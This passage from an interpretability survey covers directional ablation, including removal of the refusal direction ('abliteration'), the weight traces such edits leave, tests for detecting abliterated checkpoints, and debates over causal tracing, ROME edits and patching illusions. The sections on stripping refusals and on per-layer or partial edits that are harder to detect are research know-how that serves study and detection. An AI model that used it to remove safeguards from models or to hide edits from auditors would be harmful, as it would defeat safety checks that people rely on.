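ROME changes a single matrix, whereas removing a direction from a model with 32 layers changes 64 matrices and the embeddings. The edit involves only one direction, but it is spread across every layer, so no single layer holds it. A localization method that returned "layer 13" would be naming one of 32 correct layers. A fairer test is to compare directions, using the cosine between the direction a method finds and the recorded $r$ as the score.

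The removal can be confined to fewer places. Sun and colleagues changed only the output matrices of the attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) that contributed most to short reasoning. These were about 2 percent of the heads, and the edit altered 0.1 percent of the model's parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shortest 5 percent of answers to grade-school problems grew from 73 to 93 tokens of reasoning on average, and their accuracy rose from 89 to 97 percent. Such an edit does have a record of its locations, which is the list of changed heads.

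The effect of a partial edit is harder to calculate, however. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that adding up the removed contributions is no longer exact when an edit changes a head but leaves the MLP in the same layer unedited, because the MLP's input changes and so does its output.

### What removal does to behavior

The algebra guarantees that the model cannot write $r$, but the effect on behavior has to be measured against a control, since any damage to the stream might change behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares removing a fitted direction with removing a random one. The fitted direction accounted for most of the behavior under study, but some instances survived its removal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up a correct answer. Its control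 is a model whose candidate direction had failed an earlier validity check. If removing that rejected direction also changed behavior, the intervention would just be disturbing the model in some general way.

Refusal is the best-studied case. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found removal less reliable in four models that reason before answering, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5 to 30 percent.

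Removing a direction can also have side effects that its name doesn't suggest. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected concepts into the activations of five models and tested whether the models could detect them. Weakening the refusal direction improved detection in all five, with peak gains between 15 and 58 percentage points after subtracting false alarms. Weakening a random direction mostly gave no improvement. Knowing which direction was removed to plant a behavior therefore doesn't provide a complete list of the edit's behavioral effects.

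Setting a component to zero can cause side effects because zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Suppose activations average 7 along $r$ for long reasoning and 2 for short reasoning. Setting the component to zero moves both outside their usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to directional ablation and reports that the method made one model, built on the recurrent RWKV architecture, produce nonsense.

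Removing a direction also doesn't remove the information that researchers used to find it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes on small models that solved formal tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. A transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on the bracket task when Jiang projected out the probe's direction at one layer. Yet a new probe trained on the altered activations read the nesting depth as accurately as before. Jiang attributes this to the model holding the same quantity in other directions as well. If an activation stores a value twice, as $(y, y)$, deleting the first coordinate ruins a probe that reads it but leaves $y$ intact in the second. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy this way, but less than 3 percent when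 Jiang removed the same number of random directions instead.

### The trace an exact edit leaves

The following is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. After an exact edit, $r^TW' = 0$ holds for every edited matrix, so all of them share one output direction that they cannot write. Let $W'_1, W'_2, \ldots$ be the edited matrices and define

$$M = \sum_m W'_m W_m'^T$$

Then $r^TMr = \sum_m \|r^TW'_m\|^2 = 0$, so $r$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue zero. Someone with only the edited weights could in principle compute $M$ and recover $r$ up to sign. Rounding the stored weights would make the eigenvalue tiny instead of exactly zero. Training gives no reason to expect a direction that no layer can write to, but some models may have directions they hardly use, so the check would need unedited models for comparison.

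The trace is even easier to see with the original weights, because each difference $W - W' = r\,(r^TW)$ has rank one and the same column vector $r$ in every layer.

Partial strength blurs the first trace. If the edit subtracts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the component, then

$$W' = W - \alpha\,r\,r^TW, \qquad r^TW' = (1-\alpha)\,r^TW$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two-dimensional example gives $r^TW' = (0.3, 0.4)$, half its old value, and no direction is missing. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models represent different kinds of good, uses $\alpha = 2$, which reverses the component, in some of its run-time experiments. In all these cases, the difference from the original weights still has rank one.

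The run-time and permanent forms are also no longer equivalent when the direction is only partly removed. The permanent edit scales each contribution to the stream once, while the run-time version scales the stream's total component along the direction at every point where it intervenes. At half strength, a component of 1 falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

Using a separate direction for each layer, as Sun and colleagues did, removes the shared column. Each layer's matrices then cannot write that layer's direction ($r_1$ in one layer, $r_2$ in the next), but no direction is missing from all of them. Editing only some heads makes the trace even harder to detect, because other heads in the same layer can still write the direction.

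### Detecting the change from activations

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to detect changes to refusal behavior from a model's activations rather than from a pattern in its weights. The study covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two were base models, three were fine-tuned to refuse less, and two were "abliterated", meaning someone had removed their refusal direction.

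The first tier of the test needs only the model under suspicion. It runs 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, computes a new difference-in-means direction and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here the $\mu$ are the average projections and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is their typical spread within a group. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5. The second tier needs the original model or a stored record of its directions. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between the old and new directions and a change in separation of less than 20 percent.

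In the Llama 3.1 8B pair, separation fell from 5.67 to 3.33, and the cosine averaged 0.45 across layers with a minimum of 0.30. Both tiers flagged this model. In the Gemma 2 9B pair, separation barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.54, and the cosine never fell below 0.70. The first tier did not flag this model. Messenger credits the second tier with catching it, but that result depends on the layer used. At the layer with the clearest separation, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 percent, both within the stated limits.

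The two edits used different procedures. The person who published the Gemma model reported that the normalization layers kept the standard weight edit from reproducing the run-time result, and used another method. The pair is therefore weak evidence of how visible an exact edit would be in Gemma.

Even the Llama result is weak evidence, because Messenger set the 3.5 threshold using these same 14 models, partly so that abliterated models would fall below it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the edited Llama model's separation is 1.82 to 5.27, which includes the threshold. When Messenger recalculated the thresholds with each model left out in turn, 10 of the 14 classifications were correct. An ordinary Mistral model scored only 1.39, so low separation does not show that a model has been edited. One fine-tuned model that complied with nearly all harmful test requests kept both its separation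 and its direction, and neither tier detected it.

Jiang's refitted probes suggest why the first tier has difficulty. The first tier computes a new direction in the edited model, where harmful and harmless prompts can still differ along directions that the edit left alone. The cosine between the old and new test directions roughly indicates how closely the removed direction matched the old one. If the old test direction has cosine $c$ with the removed direction, and the edit changes nothing else about the difference between the two groups, the new test direction has cosine $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with the old one. A fall to 0.30 would correspond to $c \approx 0.95$, meaning the edit had removed almost exactly the direction the test was measuring.

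### Comparing with the original

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, repeated Messenger's tests on a larger collection, with 57 public models whose refusals someone had removed and 37 with harmless changes such as ordinary fine-tuning or merging. Hurtado added two measurements that both need a trusted original. The first takes the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original model's direction, without computing a new one, and divides the edited model's gap by the original's. The second measures what share of the weight difference a single rank-one component accounts for:

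$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the difference, in decreasing order. A plain removal gives $E_1 = 1$, as the derivation predicts. The table shows the results on model families that Hurtado had held out when setting the thresholds.

| Test | Needs the original | Edited models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger's first tier | No | 35% | 6% |
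| Messenger's second tier | Yes | 42% | 20% |
| Gap along the original direction | Yes | 83% | 27% |
| Rank-one share of the weight difference | Yes | 72% | 11% |
| Gap and rank-one share combined | Yes | 90% | 11% |

Of the two new measurements, the gap along one removed direction can miss much of the change when an edit removes several, although the weight difference still has low rank. The other, the rank-one share, does not identify the behavior. It was also 1 for a model to which researchers had added refusals and for a model that still refused after losing an unrelated direction.

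Detection is much less consistent without the original weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) detects behaviors introduced by fine-tuning, using the singular vectors with the largest singular values of the weight difference. When the method was applied to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. The method's focus on the largest singular values also makes it a poor fit for an exact removal, which would show up among the smallest singular values of the edited matrices.

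Published pairs of original and edited models are convenient for such tests, but their records are incomplete. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes an edited Gemma model whose chat template (the fixed text around a user's message) differed from the original's. The first run mixed the effect of the template with that of the edit, so the researchers discarded it and repeated the comparison with the original template.

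## Does causal tracing predict where an edit works?

Removing a direction exactly requires no choice of layer, because it changes every layer. ROME changes one layer, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing maps averaged over many facts. They took the success of their edits as support for the view that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". If so, tracing a particular fact should show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction fact by fact and found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success.

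### The test on 652 facts

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. A fact counted as known if the true object appeared within the first 36 tokens of the model's continuation, which left 652 facts. Their tracing maps peaked in very different places. Many peaks lay in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT edit successfully in this model. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so these are the layers numbered 3 to 8 in the earlier description of MEMIT.)

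They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. This gave almost 6,000 edits with two measurements each. The tracing effect was the fraction of the lost probability that returned when they restored five adjacent MLP outputs around the edited layer, at whichever token gave the largest value. The rewrite score was the share of the possible gain in the new object's probability that the edit achieved. An edit that raised this probability from 0.01 to 0.97 would score 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97.

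Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were no easier to rewrite there than facts with a small one, although they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also fitted three linear regressions to the rewrite scores and compared their $R^2$, the share of variance each explains. The tracing effect alone gave 0.016. The edited layer alone, which predicts each edit's score as the average for its layer, gave 0.947. Using both gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance.

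### Whether a ceiling weakens the test

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Such high scores leave little variation between facts for tracing to predict, even if some facts were harder to rewrite than others. Hase and colleagues tuned each editing method to score no more than 99 percent on a sample of facts, so that it would not sacrifice performance on paraphrases and neighboring facts, but that limit was still close to the maximum.

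The ceiling also affects how to interpret the 0.947. The published prediction errors imply that edits at layer 28 scored close to zero on average, and the gap between that layer and the other eight accounts for nearly all the variance in ROME's rewrite score. Edits fail there because ROME optimizes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention remains to carry that output to the end of the prompt.

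The ceiling weakens the test, but measurements with more room to vary give tracing little more support. The choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variation in the paraphrase score, so most of the variation was between facts edited at the same layer. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 30.3 percent. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, it rose from 62.0 to 62.9 percent. This average was somewhat negatively correlated with the tracing effect at most layers.

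The high scores also show that ROME could rewrite facts at layers where tracing had found little effect. This is evidence against the idea that an edit must replace a fact where the model stores it.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores the true answer on a noisy prompt, while ROME installs a false answer on a clean one. Tracing results might match edit success better if the two tasks were more alike, so Hase and colleagues compared the standard edit, which they call Error Injection, with four variants. In their example, the standard edit changes the model's answer for where the Autonomous University of Madrid is from Spain to Sweden.

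Tracing Reversal makes the model answer the clean prompt with the answer it gave to the noisy one. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain", and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing is the closest to tracing because it raises the probability of "Spain" on the noisy prompt, but it does so by changing weights instead of restoring activations.

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary gradient descent with a limit on how far any weight may move. The five-layer methods can change exactly the layers whose outputs tracing restores. In the table, the first number is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the edited layer explains, and the second is the additional percentage that the tracing effect explains.

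| Task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

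Tracing adds at most 3.2 points. It helps most clearly in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where facts with larger tracing effects were easier to edit at many layers. This is probably because of the noisy prompt, since Fact Amplification has the same target answer without the noise and gains only about one point. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. It is perhaps most surprising that tracing helps so little with Fact Erasure, because knowing where a fact is ought to help with removing it.

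The conclusion held in many other checks. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on ZSRE, a dataset of natural questions, where the choice of edit layer explained 79.5 percent of the variance in rewrite scores and tracing alone explained 4.2 percent. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about two percentage points to the variance explained. Restoring ten layers instead of five made almost no difference, and neither did locating facts by setting activations to zero. Measuring the tracing effect only at the subject's last token, where ROME intervenes, produced no positive correlation with rewrite scores at any layer.

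Facts might be so spread out that every layer is a partly right place to edit. To check this, Hase and colleagues picked out 74 facts with large tracing effects in only a few layers. If location mattered for editing, it should have mattered most for these facts, but tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME.

### What tracing got right

Because of these results, Hase and colleagues treat locating a fact and editing it as separate questions. To explain the results, they suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at earlier or later layers. But they point out that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They don't resolve this conflict.

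They also defend tracing, noting that its averaged maps drew attention to the subject's last token and the early-to-middle MLPs. Later editing experiments confirmed that both were good places to edit on average.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides newer evidence on which token to edit. These models fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, and every token can draw on the whole text. In one such model, LLaDA-1.5, MEMIT succeeded on 95 percent of facts when it edited at the subject's last token, 68 percent at the first, and 41 percent at the token just after the subject. Tracing also pointed to the last subject token in most models. In DiffuGPT-m, a small model, tracing peaked at the first subject token, but edits still worked best at the last, with 91 percent success compared with 62 percent at the first. So tracing found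 the right region, but its exact peak did not reliably predict the best token to edit.

Park and Jo tested this for layers by moving a four-layer editing window through two models and comparing edit success with the average tracing effect at each position. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked at layers far beyond those that tracing identified. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so Dream's low correlation reflects a mismatch between where these methods locate facts and where edits work.

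The 0.98 correlation is consistent with the near-zero correlations Hase and colleagues found. Park and Jo compared layers, using averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared different facts edited at the same layer. Two measures that are both high in the early-to-middle layers and low in the later ones will correlate strongly across layers, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

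### Choosing a layer in newer models

Some researchers now skip tracing and measure editing success directly. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama 3 8B. Layer 1, counting from 0, was best, with ROME scoring 100 percent on rewriting, 98 percent on paraphrase and 86 percent on neighborhood. The same layer was best in Llama 2 7B, for which an earlier study had recommended layer 5. Park and Jo's own search favored layers 1 to 4 in the chat version of Llama 3 8B but layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a layer that works well in one model may work poorly in another.

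*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares ways of choosing one layer to use for all edits to a model. For each fact in a sample, the paper's own method computes the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer and takes their inner product. It then sums these products over the facts and picks the layer with the largest total. The table shows the overall score, as a percentage, for r-ROME edits on ZSRE.

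| Model | Random layer | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 63.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

Tracing beats a random choice in all three models, so it is somewhat useful for choosing one layer for all facts. However, the random baseline averages only three layers, and the advantage isn't consistent across the individual scores. In Gemma 3, edits at the traced layer carried over to rephrased questions less often than edits at random layers (70% against 77%), but they disturbed other facts much less.

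Datta and colleagues also tried every layer for each fact to find the best one. On CounterFact, using the best layer for each fact gave GPT-2 XL a rewrite accuracy of 100 percent, while the best fixed layer gave 98.7 percent. Even a perfect method for locating individual facts could therefore have gained only 1.3 points over the best fixed layer. There was more to gain on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the best layer for each fact gave 89.0 percent, the best fixed layer 82.6 and the traced layer 68.9.

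The best fixed layer also depends on the data and the measure. In Gemma 3 12B, the layer with the best overall score ranged from 11 to 41 across five datasets. But across the three models, using a layer chosen on a different dataset lowered rewrite accuracy by only about two points on average, which suggests that many layers are almost equally good.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found small differences in edit success between layer choices. Edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2 percent of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8 percent at the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the success rate to 96.0 percent but lowered one of the two generalization scores.

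The layer where causal tracing peaks can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts are identical up to the end of the tower's name, so the model computes the same clean states there. The difference between their peaks must therefore come from the later words or the random noise added during tracing. These examples are hand-picked, but they show why a peak for one prompt shouldn't be taken as the layer where a fact is stored.

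Some papers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) picks the adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model it edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, where its traces depended much more on the MLPs than on attention.

Researchers can plant a target at any layer where the edit works, as long as they record which layer they used. Choosing that layer by causal tracing is risky if the target will later test a tracing method, because a method that always returned the layer where tracing effects peak on average would then get the right answer without detecting the edit.

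### Locating the lookup instead of the output

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) accepts the criticism of causal tracing but argues that a different kind of localization helps. Tracing measures how much a component affects the final answer. According to the paper, this favors components that extract a fact and put it into words over those that look it up. An edit to the extraction step could leave the old fact in the model, and a different kind of question might still elicit it.

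To find the lookup step, they trained linear probes at every layer of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to predict which sport an athlete plays, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned equally large sets of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, as well as the whole model.

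Only the edits to the lookup layers still worked to a meaningful degree when multiple-choice questions replaced the original prompt. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information when the edits were to components chosen by tracing, compared with about 20 percent when they were to the lookup layers.

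The relearning gap appeared in only this one task. When Guo and colleagues edited CounterFact facts instead, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever components they had changed. When they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most choices of components worked about equally well, though editing the lookup layers worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

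The experiment also differs from that of Hase and colleagues in that it uses fine-tuning instead of ROME, edits groups of facts and tests how robust the edits are. The two results are compatible. If editing nearly any layer can change the answer to one prompt, the choice of layer may matter only on harder tests.

### What the correlations leave open

In all these studies, training determined how the model stored the facts, so the researchers could only compare facts that already differed in many ways, including the model's confidence in them. Park and Jo found that tracing at the peak recovered 86 percent of the lost probability for the third of facts that Llama 3 8B was most confident about and 73 percent for the third it was least confident about. Confident facts may also be harder to overwrite. If so, facts with large tracing effects would be harder to edit at any layer, which could cancel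 out a real benefit of editing the layer that tracing identifies.

Hase and colleagues' regressions include only the layer and the tracing effect, so they can't rule this out. Comparing each fact only with itself across layers would remove the problem, but most rewrite scores with ROME would still be near the maximum.

A correlation near zero also can't show whether tracing found the right place. The correlation could be near zero because tracing pointed to the wrong layer. It could also be near zero even though tracing located the fact correctly, if the edit overrode the fact from another layer or worked through a route the model doesn't normally use. Telling these cases apart requires a fact whose location is known before tracing begins.

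## Does a successful edit show where something is stored?

Researchers often use an edit to confirm a location that another method proposed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a component that might control a behavior, collect and change its activations, and let the model produce new outputs. If the behavior changes as expected, they take this as evidence that the component holds the behavior. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way when they took ROME's success as support for localized facts.

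Inferring where information is stored from a successful edit requires a comparison with edits at other components. If an equally good edit works at most of them too, success at one component is weak evidence that the information is stored there.

### Editing random attention heads

Wang and Veitch made this comparison for truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They began by repeating an earlier steering experiment, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). ITI trains a linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, ITI adds a steering vector to each selected head's output. This vector is the rescaled difference between the head's average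 activations on truthful and false answers. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by saying nothing.

Wang and Veitch initially found that the selected heads scored significantly higher than 16 random sets of 16 heads given the same steering ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. A head with an inaccurate probe may also get a noisy vector, so steering could fail there even if a better vector would work. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They paired truthful and false answers to the same question and trained the edit with IPO, an alignment method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, up to a set margin. In each layer,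 the edit has the form

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (q^T o)\sum_h W_h s_h$$

where $r$ is the residual stream after the layer's usual attention output, $o$ holds the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training finds the steering vectors $s_h$ and a vector $q$ that sets the strength of the edit from the current activations. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set $s_h$ to zero for all the others. For comparison, they also aligned the model with rank-one updates to the attention output matrices of every layer, without confining them to any heads.

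The unrestricted training combined truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly, far better than ITI. The best edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though ITI had achieved little at those same random heads. The results at random heads weaken what would normally count as strong evidence for the location.

Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, the edit worked about as well as aligning the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work as well. Edits to the other 19 worked less well, so the choice of head matters, but success at one head doesn't show that the model stores truthfulness there.

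In the formula, only the steering vectors are confined to the chosen heads, while $q$ can read every head in the layer. The single-head result therefore shows that one head is enough to write the change, but not that this head also contains the information that determines how strong the change should be.

The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probes may have found heads related to what the model "knows", though they don't consider this rigorous evidence. Their experiment covers one behavior in one model. It shows that a successful edit alone can't establish where something is stored, but not how often such edits are misleading.

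### How a patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can work in a component that plays no part in the behavior. They studied *subspace patching*, which replaces only part of an activation. For a direction $d$ of length 1, it changes the activation $x$ of the target prompt to

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (d^Tx_{\text{source}} - d^Tx)\,d$$

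where $x_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from another prompt. The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along $d$ and if later computation responds to a change along $d$. A direction that the model really uses for the feature has both properties. But $d$ can also get them from two unrelated directions. A *causally disconnected* direction varies with the feature but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction could change the output but hardly varies in normal runs.

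Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the feature, but no later part of the model uses it. The output depends on coordinate $b$, which is always 0. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a prompt with activation $(1, 0)$ into one with $(-1, 0)$.

| Direction patched | Resulting activation | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
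| $b$ alone | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | +1 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, -1)$ | −1 |
| Both coordinates | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |

Patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves part of the difference in $a$ into $b$. The output changes as if the researcher had found the feature, but through a pathway the model never used. Copying the entire activation does not change the output.

The table also shows why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction, as $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ does in the table.

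Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them as the giver of something. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the right completion is "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability mainly to attention heads and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP's hidden activations and the residual stream after layer 8 for the information about which name came first. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns by gradient descent which direction to patch. The first number in the table is the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100 percent, the model on average preferred the wrong name.

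| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction lies in the null space of the MLP's second matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix maps to zero. The matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions have no effect on its output. If the model really uses a direction, removing the disconnected part should not change the direction's effect, but here most of the effect disappeared. The residual stream direction passed a similar test, in which "disconnected" meant that the attention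 heads known to use the information could not read it. DAS can therefore find genuine directions as well as spurious ones.

### Why ROME can work where a fact isn't stored

Makelov and colleagues then tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched activations at the last token of the subject's name, for example from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower. Patching along the directions that DAS learned could change the answer from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the model's preference between the two answers.

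Any such patch has a matching ROME edit. Take the activation of the Eiffel Tower prompt as the key $k_*$, and the output of the MLP's second matrix $W$ after the patch as the value:

$$v_* = Wk_* + (d^Tx_{\text{source}} - d^Tk_*)\,Wd$$

ROME's formula then gives a rank-one update that makes the weight matrix return exactly this value for this key. The patch acts on one token in one run, while the edit stays in the weights and affects every token. Makelov and colleagues compared the model's predictions under the patch and the edit and found negligible differences.

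The correspondence also works in the other direction, though only approximately. For each of a set of ROME edits, the researchers looked for a vector $d$, of any length, such that replacing the activation $x$ with $x - (d^Tx)\,d$ would have the same effect without changing the weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions had very similar effects. When the researchers removed the part of $d$ that the original weight matrix $W$ ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The activation intervention therefore depended on information about the subject that the layer contained but $W$ did not use.

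This explains how an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little, as in Hase and colleagues' experiments. ROME requires keys that distinguish the subject from other subjects, and later layers that respond to the new value. A layer can provide the keys even if it plays no role in recalling the original object, because the subject's name has already shaped the residual stream that enters it. Makelov and colleagues don't consider the edit spurious, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

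The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The close match covers layers 20 to 35, but Meng and colleagues edited layer 18. Makelov and colleagues also judged success only by the rewrite score and by how much the edit disturbed the layer's output in general. And a layer that contains an unused route may also store the original fact.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

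Their main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which adds a third coordinate $c$ to the two above. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2b + c$, so the input reaches the output through $c$. Patching $c$ from input 5 into input 1 correctly gives an output of 5. But part of $c$'s direction, $(0,0,1)$, lies in the null space of the output weights, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct would fail the test.

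That result depends on not rescaling the shorter vector. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ to the activation $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is again 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The supposedly illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. So with rescaling, the test doesn't wrongly reject the correct direction, but it can't distinguish the two in this network.

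Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, although GPT-2 Small gets 91.6 percent of them right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage reduction in preference can reflect a tiny change in probability. For example, if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it would fall by about 50 percent. In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so it may not work for any other facts.

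The original paper already answers part of this objection. Several components contribute to the name-position signal, so a component that removes half of the preference can matter even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also tested the name directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. Overfitting remains a fair concern for the fact directions. The conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reports that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply. The overfitting objection matters less for the explanation of ROME, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact.

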